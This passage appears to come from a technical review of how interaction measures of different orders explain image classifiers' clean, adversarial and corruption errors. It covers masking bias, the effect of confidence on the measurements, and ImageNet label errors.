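The interaction between patches 1 and 2 is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6 when patch 3 is masked and 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2 when it is visible. A positive interaction means the two patches together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means they raise it by less.

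The order m of an interaction is the number of other patches visible during the measurement. The interaction of order m between i and j, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), is the average of Δv(i, j, S) over all sets S of m other patches. Orders run from 0 to n − 2. In the example, each order has only one such set, so the pair's interaction is 0.6 at order 0 and 0.2 at order 1.

The average over the orders is 0.4. Game theorists call this average the Shapley interaction index. It equals the change in patch 1's Shapley value when patch 2 goes from always masked to always visible, here from 0.2 to 0.6.

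Ren and colleagues prove that the score for the whole image is a weighted sum of these quantities:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σᵢ [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + Σ over i ≠ j, Σ over m of wₘ I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j)

with wₘ = (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))

The sum over i ≠ j counts each pair twice, once as (1, 2) and once as (2, 1). For three patches, w₀ is 1/3 and w₁ is 1/6, so each pair has a total weight of 2/3 at order 0 and 1/3 at order 1. Patch 3 has no interaction with either of the others at order 0 and an interaction of −0.4 with each at order 1. The sum then works out as follows:

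| | Single patches | Order 0 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.6 |
| Weight | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, the score for the whole picture.

The weights fall with order because an interaction of order m affects how much patch i adds to the score only when more than m other patches are visible. Going from m to m + 1 other visible patches changes the average amount that i adds by the average interaction of order m between i and the rest. This change carries over to every larger number of visible patches. The Shapley value averages over all n possible numbers of other visible patches, from 0 to n − 1, and the interaction of order m counts in n − 1 − m of them.

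With 256 patches, the weight is 242/65,280 at order 13, when about 5% of the patches are visible, and 12/65,280 at order 243, when about 95% are. The same shift in every pair's interaction would therefore move the score about twenty times as far at order 13 as at order 243. A graph of raw interactions, which leaves out these weights, makes high orders look more important to the prediction than they are.

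### Local and global patterns

Researchers usually take low-order interactions to reflect local patterns, such as edges and small textures, and high-order interactions to reflect global ones, such as an object's outline or its relation to the background. Most of the evidence for this comes from *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2021).

In their most direct test, Cheng and colleagues built two training sets by pasting bird heads onto small photographs. In the first, the network had to tell whole heads from partial ones, so it needed to check many parts at once. In the second, it had to tell whether a picture contained a head, so a beak or an eye was enough. Networks trained on the first set had stronger high-order interactions. Among ImageNet pictures, those that produced strong high-order interactions included hourglasses and irons, whose overall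 shape hardly varies, and red-breasted mergansers, ducks that the network recognised partly by the water around them. Mountain bikes and stone walls produced weak ones.

In a third experiment, the team added faint noise to some training images and gave them random labels, so that the network could learn these labels only by memorising the images. Interactions above order 0.8n contributed more to the score on these images than on normal ones. A strong high-order interaction may therefore reflect memorisation of a particular image as well as a global shape.

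Order counts how many other patches are visible, regardless of their distance from each other, and the program picks them at random from the whole image. An order-0 interaction can be between patches in opposite corners, and two neighbouring patches that together show an eye can interact at order 250. The highest order can also be described more simply, as the effect of removing just two patches from the full image. Cheng and colleagues concede that high-order interactions can count as simple in this sense. "Low order" and "high order" are safest to read as "in a mostly masked image" and "in a nearly complete image". Some experiments support linking low order to local patterns and high order to global ones, but that link isn't part of the measurement.

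### What attacks change

Ren and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of six ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, a Wide-ResNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They also tested PointNet++, a classifier of 3D shapes. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and adjusted the attacks so that each had about the same effect on the network's raw scores. Some attacks were designed to produce any wrong class and others a chosen one. The reward v was the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true class.

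The attacks mainly changed high-order interactions. In the ordinary ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions at orders below 0.5n fell only slightly. High-order interactions rose for the wrong class that the network predicted after the attack. Lengthening the attack from 4 steps to 32 roughly tripled the change at each of the five high orders measured.

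Adversarial training spread the change over more orders. The paper gives each order's share of the total change for two versions of ResNet-18. The weighted columns below apply the decomposition's weights to those shares to show roughly how much each range of orders contributed to the fall in the score.

| Orders measured | Ordinary network, raw share | Ordinary, weighted | Adversarially trained, raw share | Adversarially trained, weighted |
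|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n to 0.5n | 5% | 21% | 27% | 56% |
| 0.6n to 0.8n | 21% | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.85n to 0.95n | 74% | 40% | 42% | 13% |

For the ordinary network, orders above one half still account for most of the effect after weighting, but the very highest orders no longer dominate. For the adversarially trained network, more than half of the effect comes from the lower orders. The measured orders are closer together at the high end, which inflates the last row in all four columns. A ResNet-50 defended by randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise, behaved like the adversarially trained networks.

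The measurement itself produces part of the main finding. PGD computes its change for the full image, but at order 0.05n the masks hide about 95% of that change. Almost any alteration spread over a picture would therefore affect high-order interactions more than low-order ones. Ren and colleagues similarly attribute the sensitivity of high orders to larger contexts containing more altered pixels. They use this to explain why attacks work, but it also makes the result weak evidence that attacks target global patterns. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help to distinguish such targeting from the effect of any spread-out alteration. The contrast between the ordinary and the adversarially trained network is better evidence, because the masks were the same for both.

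To explain that contrast, the team measured how consistently a pair of patches affects the score across different contexts. They divided the size of the average Δv by the average size of Δv. The ratio is 1 if a pair raises the score by 0.3 in every context, and 0 if it raises the score by 0.3 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 0.3 in the others. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders. The team proposes that these networks' low-order patterns are specific to one class, so an attacker who starts with a picture of a peacock has few patterns to reuse in getting it classified as a bicycle. The ratios fit this explanation, but the team did not test whether raising them without adversarial training makes a network robust.

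They tested the effect of removing high-order interactions from an attacked image. Dropping a random fraction α of the pixels removes every interaction above order of about (1 − α)n, because only about (1 − α)n pixels remain visible. On the ordinary ResNet-18, dropping 10% of the pixels restored the correct label for 20% of the adversarial images, and dropping 30% restored it for 44%. Masking one square covering a quarter of the image restored it for only 7%. But the program filled each dropped pixel with the average of its surroundings, which also smooths away some of the attacker's fine pattern. They also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so these images were only just across the decision boundary, and many small disturbances might have moved them back.

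### Networks steered towards low or high orders

If high-order interactions make a network vulnerable, training it to rely on them less should make it more robust. Deng, Ren and colleagues tested this in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), after finding that ordinary training favours some orders of interaction over others.

They measured the strength of each order by averaging the absolute value of every pair's interaction. Strength was high for orders below about 0.1n and above about 0.9n, and low around 0.5n. They found this U shape in image classifiers of several designs, in networks for 3D shapes and for text, and in small networks trained on tables of data. The shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and then hardly changed.

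Their explanation is that middle orders have the most possible contexts. There are C(n − 2, m) ways to choose m visible patches from the n − 2 that are not in the pair, and this number is largest when m is about half of n. Each context pushes the weights of the network in its own direction during training. If these pushes average to zero, as the proof assumes, their mean gets smaller as the number of contexts grows. The strength of the training signal at order m is then proportional to

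(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) × 1 / √C(n − 2, m)

The formula produces a U shape, but it fits the measurements only after an adjustment. With 256 patches, the number of contexts at the middle order is about 10⁷⁵, and the signal there would be more than 10³⁷ times weaker than at order 0. Deng and colleagues replace the patch count n with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant. A middle-order interaction may also be weak because two patches help each other in some half-masked images and hinder each other in others, so the average is close to zero.

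An extra term in the training loss steered which orders of interaction the network learned. The network scores the same input twice, with a different fraction of it visible each time. Subtracting a scaled copy of one score from the other leaves mainly the interactions in a chosen range of orders. One version of the term trains the network to classify correctly from this difference alone, which strengthens those interactions. The other trains it to be unable to tell the classes apart from the difference, which weakens them. Weakening orders above 0.7n produced the low-order networks, weakening those below 0.5n produced the high-order networks, and strengthening those from 0.3n to 0.7n produced the mid-order networks.

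The team then attacked these networks with PGD. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Census data, 5 layers | Census data, 8 layers | TV data, 5 layers | TV data, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.4 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| Ordinary | 38.2 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| Mid-order | 15.9 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| High-order | 7.3 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |

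Low-order networks were the most robust in all four cases, by about three to five points over ordinary training, and high-order networks were the least robust. This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks. But none of the inputs were images. One dataset describes people in a census, with 12 variables per example, and the other describes segments of television broadcasts, with 10. With 10 variables, the highest order is 8, and "orders above 0.7n" means only orders 7 and 8. These tables also have no equivalent of local texture or global shape. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, an earlier version of the work, noted that high-order interactions are stronger on these tables than on images, perhaps because tabular tasks depend on them more.

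In the experiments on images, low-order versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 had a smaller gap between training loss and test loss. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.38, compared with 0.58 after ordinary training and 0.76 for the high-order version. Low-order networks also performed about equally well whether random parts of a picture or only its outer parts were missing, whereas high-order networks did much better when the centre was intact. This difference supports the link between high orders and overall shape. The experiments leave open whether training an image classifier to favour low orders protects it from attacks. The added loss term also exposes the network to masked inputs during training, which may have separate benefits.

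### Problems with masking

All of these measurements depend on how a network responds to images with masked patches, which ordinary training images don't contain. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed criticism of this practice, and it covers any method that explains a network by removing parts of its input.

They masked patches of ImageNet pictures in black and recorded the labels that a ResNet-50 gave. As they masked more patches, the network increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the picture showed. Its answer changed quickly even when they masked the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the original one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that removing pixels at random can confuse a network more than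 removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern is new information.

For a ResNet, interactions of order below about 0.75n, which is most of the range, come from images with more than a quarter of their patches masked, so they partly measure the network's reaction to a grid of blank squares. Comparing clean and attacked images under the same masks reduces this problem, but only if the blank squares affect both the same way.

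Changing the filler does not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues repeated their experiment on ResNet-18 with masked patches set to zero instead of the average, and attacks still changed high orders most. But Jain and colleagues found much the same bias whether they filled patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still reveals some of its content. Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, a popular method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. When they ran it on the ResNet with eight different filler colours, the regions it picked as most important agreed little more than random choices would.

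Two remedies worked better. The first was to black out half of the patches during training so that masked images resembled the training data, but this produces a different network from the one under study. The second was to use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a list, so a patch can be deleted without leaving a blank square. With patches deleted, a small transformer usually gave its original label or a related one. A ResNet cannot skip a patch because it slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels.

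### Score and sampling

The measured interaction also depends on the choice of score. Ren and colleagues used log p, where p is the probability of the true class, while Deng and colleagues and Sumiyasu and colleagues used log(p / (1 − p)). The two scores are almost the same when p is small, but when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, log p increases by only about 0.1 and log(p / (1 − p)) by 2.4. If either of two patches is enough to make the network nearly certain of the true class, adding the other barely raises log p, and the pair gets a negative interaction simply because log p is already close to its maximum of 0. This happens mostly at high orders, where the network already receives nearly the whole image.

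An exact calculation is infeasible because each pair in a 256-patch image has 2²⁵⁴ possible contexts. Ren and colleagues sampled 200 random pairs per image and 100 contexts for each pair at each order. Every Δv needs four scores, so one order of one image takes up to 80,000 runs of the network. Averaging signed interactions largely cancels sampling errors. Measures of strength, like the one behind the U shape, take absolute values before averaging, so the errors inflate the measured strength instead of cancelling.

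The choice of pairs can also bias the result. The decomposition requires an average over all pairs, but Sumiyasu and colleagues drew only pairs whose patches lie within two patches of each other. Neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and may interact more than distant ones, so the two averages can differ.

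## Patch cooperation in clean, adversarial and corruption errors

In October 2022, Sumiyasu and colleagues used interactions to compare all three kinds of error. They found a different pattern for each and concluded that the three have different causes. The patterns give this conclusion some support, but much of the difference between them may come from how confident the networks were in their wrong labels and how heavily the team altered the images.

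### The comparison

The team tested four networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and Swin-T and DeiT-Ti are vision transformers. For each network, the team compared the interactions in three sets of misclassified images with those in clean images that the network labelled correctly. Each set contained fifty images.

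The adversarial errors came from running the iterative fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD, on clean images that the network had labelled correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The corruption errors came from ImageNet-C images with fog at severity 5, the highest level, and the test was later repeated with Gaussian noise.

They divided each image into 256 patches and sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches, with 100 contexts per pair, at 13 orders from 0 to the maximum. The reward was log(p / (1 − p)) for the true class. This gave up to a million values of Δv for each order and set of images. The graphs show the median of these values and a band containing the middle half of them. A wide band means strong interactions, even if the positive and negative ones balance and the median is close to zero.

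Most earlier studies discarded the sign of the interactions. Without the sign, all four networks look much alike, with strong interactions at low and high orders, but their signed interactions differ. In a photograph of a shark, most of the strongly positive pairs lay on the shark's body, and most pairs with almost no interaction lay in the surrounding sea. At middle orders, strongly negative pairs also clustered on the body. Sumiyasu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning the network had learned details of its training images that don't help with new ones, but did not test this explanation.

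### Results for each kind of error

The table describes how misclassified images differed from correctly classified clean ones.

| Kind of error | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No clear difference at any order | Mostly negative at order 0, where correct predictions are mostly positive |
| Adversarial | Strongly negative from about order 0.8n upward | Slightly more negative, with a wide spread on both sides of zero from the middle orders upward |
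| Corruption (fog) | Weaker at low orders, moderately stronger at high orders | The same pattern but clearer, especially at orders 0.05n to 0.1n |

AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18, and DeiT-Ti behaved like Swin-T except on clean errors. Gaussian noise produced much the same pattern as fog in every network except AlexNet.

Sumiyasu and colleagues interpret the ResNet-18 results as three different failures. When the network misclassifies a clean image, it picks up the same kinds of cooperation between patches as when it classifies correctly. An adversarial attack replaces useful cooperation with false global patterns. Fog destroys local cooperation and leaves the network with unhelpful global patterns.

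The adversarial result has the most support, because Ren and colleagues had already tested more networks with a different attack and found that it mainly lowered high-order interactions. The results for clean and corruption errors come from this study alone.

The team also presents the difference on clean errors as a property of vision transformers, though they found it only in Swin-T, one of the two they tested. They acknowledge in their appendix that the other, DeiT-Ti, showed no distinct difference at low orders. The Swin-T result also rests on less data than the rest of the graph, because each pair has only one possible context at order 0 and sampling it 100 times adds nothing. The fifty images therefore give at most 10,000 distinct values there, instead of a million.

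### Attacks that transfer between networks

An attack transfers if an image altered to fool one network also fools another. Sumiyasu and colleagues generated adversarial images with ResNet-18 and with Swin-T. At each order, they split the images into halves with higher and lower average interactions, then tested both halves on Swin-T and the convolutional networks ResNet-18, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet.

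Images with higher high-order interactions transferred better when the attacks were made with ResNet-18 but worse when they were made with Swin-T. The team compares this with other researchers' finding that attacks on convolutional networks mostly change fine detail, while those on transformers mostly change broader patterns.

If the result is reliable, high-order interactions can't be interpreted the same way in both networks, even for a single kind of error. But each half contained only about 25 images, so a single image changes its success rate by about four percentage points. The results at different orders also come from the same images, so a steady trend across orders is weaker evidence than it would be if each order had been tested on separate images.

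### The effect of confidence

The reward in this study is the score of the true class, which is low whenever the network is confident in a wrong label. The decomposition in the previous section splits this score into the score for a fully masked image, the effects of single patches and a weighted sum of interactions. The score for a fully masked image cannot change, because masking leaves the same blank picture whatever was underneath. Ren and colleagues report that the single-patch effects are usually small enough to ignore. When the score falls, nearly all of the fall must therefore appear as lower interactions, whatever caused the error.

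With 256 patches, the score falls by 1 if the average interaction falls by 1/32,640 at every order, or by 1/1,275 only at orders above 0.8n. The next table applies the second figure to three hypothetical errors, all starting from a correct prediction with a true-class probability of 90%, or a score of 2.2.

| Probability of the true class after the error | Score | Fall in score | Fall in the average interaction above order 0.8n |
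|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.4 | 3.6 | 0.003 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 6.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | 16.0 | 0.013 |

Suppose typical clean errors resemble the first row, fog errors the second and adversarial errors the third. Clean errors would then look almost like correct predictions, fog errors would differ moderately and adversarial errors would differ a lot. This ranking matches the one in ResNet-18 at high orders, and it would appear even if the same fault caused all three kinds of error.

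For an attack, most of this fall should appear at high orders, because masks hide most of the attacker's change at low orders. The change in interactions should also look large there, because high orders have small weights and so must change more to produce a given fall in score. A fall that came entirely from orders 0.3n to 0.5n would need only about a sixth of the average change in the table. Strongly negative high-order interactions are therefore roughly what one would expect from any faint, widespread change to an image that greatly lowers the true-class score.

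The decomposition doesn't fully determine the curves Sumiyasu and colleagues plotted, because it applies to averages over all pairs and they used medians for nearby pairs. It also doesn't directly constrain the width of the bands. Confidence therefore doesn't readily explain the weaker low-order interactions under fog, which makes them the study's best evidence for a separate mechanism.

One could test the effect of confidence by comparing errors with the same true-class score. Ren and colleagues took a step toward this by adjusting each attack to lower the network's raw score for the true class by about 8. Sumiyasu and colleagues did not match their three kinds of error in this way.

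### The size of the alterations

The attack was much larger than necessary. In a separate test, Sumiyasu and colleagues measured how often smaller attacks succeeded on 1,000 correctly classified images per network.

| ℓ∞ budget, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Success against ResNet-18 | Success against Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.3% |
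| 16 | 100% | 100% |

An attack budget of 0.5, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, fooled ResNet-18 on 92.4% of images. The main experiment used a budget 32 times as large. An iterative attack can keep lowering the true-class score after the label has changed, so many of the adversarial images were probably far past the decision boundary. Images just across the boundary might not have such negative interactions.

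The same budget also affects Swin-T less, and an attack on it needs about twice the budget to reach the same success rate. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that Swin-T's smaller shift towards negative interactions reflects its greater robustness. But at 16/255 the attack always succeeds against both networks, so the smaller shift may only mean that the score fell less in Swin-T.

Fog at severity 5 heavily alters every patch by making it pale, while an attack of at most 16/255 changes each patch only slightly. The contrast at low orders, where only a few patches are visible, may therefore reflect how much each patch changed instead of how the errors arise. Fog also brings visible patches closer to the average colour used for masking, so uncovering them may affect the score less. This second explanation doesn't work for Gaussian noise, which weakened low-order interactions in three of the four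 networks even though it makes patches look less like the masking colour.

Nor are large changes at high orders specific to attacks. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied random perturbations with a related measure, the Harsanyi dividend. It assigns an effect to a whole group of patches, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, which disappears if any member of the group is masked. For a group S, it is

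D(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

In the three-patch example from the previous section, the group of all three patches has a dividend of −0.4, so the interaction between patches 1 and 2 drops from 0.6 to 0.2 when patch 3 becomes visible. In general, Δv(i, j, S) is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains i and j and whose other members, if any, are in S. A high-order interaction therefore includes the dividends of many large groups.

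Ren, Deng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of how networks respond to random perturbations, that the dividends of larger groups are more sensitive to those perturbations. The proof doesn't directly apply to pair interactions, which are a different measure, but it gives a reason to expect any disturbance to affect high-order interactions most. Fog, noise and attacks could all strengthen high-order interactions for this reason.

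### Fog, noise and a common signature

Sumiyasu and colleagues chose fog and Gaussian noise because adversarial training makes networks worse on fog but better on noise. Apart from AlexNet, the networks still showed similar interactions under both corruptions, and the team calls the two kinds of misclassification similar "in a sense".

Adversarial training has opposite effects on fog errors and noise errors, but the two could still share a cause. Both corruptions might destroy the same local patterns, with adversarial training helping the network ignore noise but not recover patterns lost in fog. The comparison does show that errors with similar interactions can respond to the same training in opposite ways, so it would be hasty to infer that two kinds of error need different remedies because their interaction patterns differ.

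### Changing the interactions

Comparing images can show which interactions accompany an error, but not which ones cause it. Deng and colleagues (2021) came closest to a causal test by training networks to favour interactions of low, middle or high order. On images, this had little effect on clean errors. Four versions of AlexNet, one trained normally and three steered towards different orders, labelled between 86.7% and 88.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Four versions of VGG-16 ranged from 90.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small pictures, the versions of a network differed by up to five points, and no version was best on all three networks.

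The effect on adversarial errors was much larger in the earlier tests on tabular data. Deng and colleagues (2025) note that the steered networks' accuracy on unmodified test data stayed close to that of the ordinary networks. Changing the interactions therefore changed adversarial errors far more than clean ones, which supports part of Sumiyasu and colleagues' conclusion. Neither paper reports attacks on image classifiers or tests of corruption errors.

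### Samples and masks

The million values for each order come from only fifty images. Values from the same image are not independent, since one unusual photograph can affect thousands of them. The bands on the graphs show how much individual interactions vary, so they don't show how much a curve would change with another fifty images.

The sets also contain different pictures. The adversarial images are pictures that the network labelled correctly before they were altered, and the alteration keeps the subject the same. The clean errors must come from other pictures, which may be harder because the object is small or partly hidden. The fog set may include images that the network would also get wrong without fog, so it may mix clean errors with errors caused by fog.

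Masking affects the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-18, like ResNet-50, is biased towards unrelated labels on masked images, and that a transformer is less biased even when they black out its patches instead of deleting them. At order 0, where at least 254 of the 256 patches are blank, Swin-T's interactions on correctly classified images were mostly positive, while ResNet-18's were a mix of positive and negative. Sumiyasu and colleagues take this as a sign that Swin-T makes more use of local cooperation, but it could also mean that a nearly blank image distorts Swin-T's predictions less.

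### Later work by the same team

No other team seems to have repeated the three-way comparison. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, who made the original comparison, used interactions again in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), this time to find the patches that a network most needs to recognize an image. For transformers, they switched from filling masked patches to deleting them. They also describe the 2022 result more cautiously, as a finding that interactions vary with the type of misclassified image.

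The MoXI method removes patches one at a time, always choosing the patch whose removal lowers the score most. In a test on 1,000 images that a small vision transformer had labelled correctly, removing 10% of the patches this way reduced accuracy to 16%. Removing the same share according to two standard ranking methods left accuracy at about 79%.

The team then corrupted the patches in the same order instead of removing them. Fog and Gaussian noise at severity 5 had similar effects, and accuracy fell fastest when MoXI chose the patches. Under attacks, accuracy instead fell slightly faster when the team chose patches by attention rollout, which ranks them by the weight that the transformer's layers give them. The attacks also tended to make larger changes to the patches that attention rollout ranked highly.

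In this experiment, corruption did the most damage in the patches whose loss would hurt the network's performance most, while an attack's damage depended more on where the attacker had concentrated the change. This is further evidence that corruption and adversarial errors differ, and it doesn't rely on comparing interactions across sets of misclassified images. But the experiment still compares severe corruptions with a small attack, and it cannot address clean errors because the network classified every image correctly at the start.

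### An experiment that could settle the question

A stronger experiment would start with many clean images that a network labels correctly. The team would make four copies of each, adding fog to one, Gaussian noise to another, an attack to the third, and random noise of the same length as the attack to the fourth. This random noise would seldom cause an error, but it would show how a faint change spread across the image affects interactions when it isn't designed to fool the network. Clean errors would have to come from other images in the same classes.

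The team would then compare only errors with similar true-class scores and similar confidence in the wrong label. They could match these by stopping the attack at any score and adjusting the strength of the fog or noise. They should also measure interactions for the wrong class, because an attack that adds false evidence should strengthen them, while a corruption that only removes evidence may not. The 2024 paper already uses a score that compares two classes to find the patches that support each label in a photograph of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat.

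Testing 1,000 images with five contexts per pair would take as many runs of the network as testing 50 images with 100 contexts per pair. The estimate for each image would be less precise, but the comparison would no longer depend on only 50 images. The pairs should come from the whole image, and the networks should be able to handle missing patches.

With these measurements, the team could train a simple program to identify the kind of error from an image's interactions, then test it on new images and other networks. If the program did no better than chance on images matched for confidence, the 2022 patterns would mostly reflect confidence. If it still beat chance, the kinds of error would differ in some way besides confidence.

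To test whether that difference causes the errors, the team would need to retrain the networks. They could use the loss term of Deng and colleagues to weaken high-order interactions in image classifiers, and train control networks on the same masked images without steering them towards any order. They would then count clean errors, boundary errors and the errors newly caused by fog and by noise. If high-order interactions contribute only to adversarial errors, the steered networks should make fewer boundary errors than the controls but about as many clean and corruption errors. If clean and corruption errors also fell, that would be evidence for a shared cause.

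## Errors traced to labels, objects and visible attributes

Comparing the photograph, its official label and the network's answer is a more direct way to look for the cause of an error than measuring interactions, which are averages over many masked copies of an image and don't describe its content. Researchers have made this comparison in great detail for clean errors on ImageNet, and much of what they found concerns the labels rather than the networks.

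### An expert review of 676 mistakes

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake that ViT-3B made on a subset of 20,000 ImageNet images. ViT-3B is a vision transformer with three billion weights that gives the official label for 89.5% of ImageNet's test images. Earlier reviewers had listed more than one acceptable label for images in the subset that needed it. Even with any of these labels counted as correct, ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes.

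A panel of five people reviewed the 676 answers and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. In one picture, the network had classified what seemed to be an ordinary yellow car as a "taxi cab". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for photographs of that city's taxis and found the same car model and number plate, so the answer was right. Overall, 298 of the answers (44%) were correct, too unclear to judge, or wrong only according to a faulty label, which left 378 mistakes.

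A network with 89.5% accuracy on the official labels should make about 2,100 errors on 20,000 images. If the subset is typical, the panel would regard fewer than a fifth of those errors as real mistakes.

The panel sorted the 378 mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
| Object outside the 1,000 classes | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
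| Misleading context | A desk with a monitor and mouse labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | A stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

They also rated about 41% of the mistakes as major, meaning a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, had similar shares of mistakes in all four categories, but it corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and made 170 new ones. Two networks can therefore make the same kinds of mistake on largely different images.

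For mistakes attributed to context, Vasudevan and colleagues also looked up the training images that the network represented most similarly to the misclassified image. ViT-3B had labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a "shovel", and the ten nearest training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. These images are a plausible cause of the mistake, but the team did not test this by retraining the network without them.

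### Sorting mistakes with a program

A panel cannot review hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to classify errors and ran it on 962 models. The program first accepts as correct any answer that matches an overlapping class, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, or names another object in the picture. It then checks whether the answer and a correct label belong to the same group, using 161 hand-made groups of similar classes. If not, it tests for an object outside ImageNet's classes, then for an image that the panel had marked as unusual. Last, it checks for context, meaning whether the predicted class often appears in pictures with a class that is present. It counts any remaining error as an unexplained failure.

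Missing labels for other objects accounted for up to 60% of a model's official errors. Among the remaining errors, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% for animals and other organisms, and up to 50% for man-made objects. Misleading context explained up to 15% for man-made objects in the best models. More accurate models had a smaller share of unexplained failures.

The order of the checks affects these shares, because an error with several possible explanations always gets the mildest one. The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, and its categories matched the panel's for 73% of the rest. Most of those matches concerned similar classes. Of the 52 mistakes the panel attributed to misleading context, the program put only seven in that category and left 23 unexplained. The trends in context errors across the 962 models therefore rest on a weak measurement, even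 though context errors are the most informative about which features a network relies on.

### Wrong labels, recounted in 2026

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) presents new labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers normally use for testing. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, and a third of the images show objects from more than one class. Of the mislabeled images, 2,763 show a single different class, 1,387 show several classes but not the official one, and 1,886 show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Some of the problems come from the classes themselves. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists examined the 269 classes of wild animals and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with others.

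Correcting the labels hardly changed the accuracy of EVA-02, the best supervised network that Volkov and colleagues tested. On images with at least one valid class, its accuracy went from 91.33% to 91.38% because two large changes nearly cancelled out. EVA-02 named a correct class on about 1,400 of the 4,150 images in this group with wrong labels, so a third of its official errors were not errors. The published figures also imply that it gave the wrong official label on at least 1,370 of these 4,150 images, since that many of its official successes would remain even if all its right answers on correctly labelled images matched the official label. These answers had counted as correct and now count as errors.

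Random guessing among 1,000 labels could not match the wrong label a third of the time, so the network must have learned the same labelling habits from its training images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. The corrected labels raised the accuracy of chatbot-style models, which depend less on ImageNet's training labels, by 6 to 10.8 points, while EVA-02's accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

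The new labels are also open to dispute. When Kisel and colleagues' annotators re-examined images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own about half the time. Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) compared Volkov and colleagues' labels with those from a 2020 relabelling and found that, for 14% of images, the two disagree on whether the official label is right.

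Wrong labels are much more common among the images that networks misclassify. Guo found them on 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong. All 66 supervised networks in the study misclassified the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, another 26% showed several labelled objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. An image that every network misclassifies is therefore more likely to have a wrong label than to expose a weakness the networks share. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, only 0.8% of the labels differ from the majority of about 50 human votes per image.

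### Label errors in the other two scores

Volkov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C inherits these labels. A wrong label therefore applies to all 75 corrupted copies of its image. Attacks on ImageNet networks use the same labels.

If a network correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph, both with and without added fog, the benchmark counts a clean error and a corruption error on the same image. This makes the two kinds of error look more closely related than they are. In the hypothetical thousand images used earlier, 160 were wrong both before and after corruption, 90 more than expected by chance. Suppose that 56 of the 200 clean errors have wrong labels, the same share as for ResNet-50, and that all 56 are still counted as wrong after corruption. Without those images, the overlap is 104, about 59 more than expected by chance, so the wrong labels would account for about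 a third of the original excess.

In the opposite case, the official label is wrong and the network has learned to give it. PGD pushes the answer away from that label. If the answer moves to the true class, the attack counts as a success, and the benchmark records a boundary error on an image the network now classifies correctly. Subtracting the clean error rate doesn't remove these cases, because the network's original answer was counted as correct.

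### Pose, background and other factors

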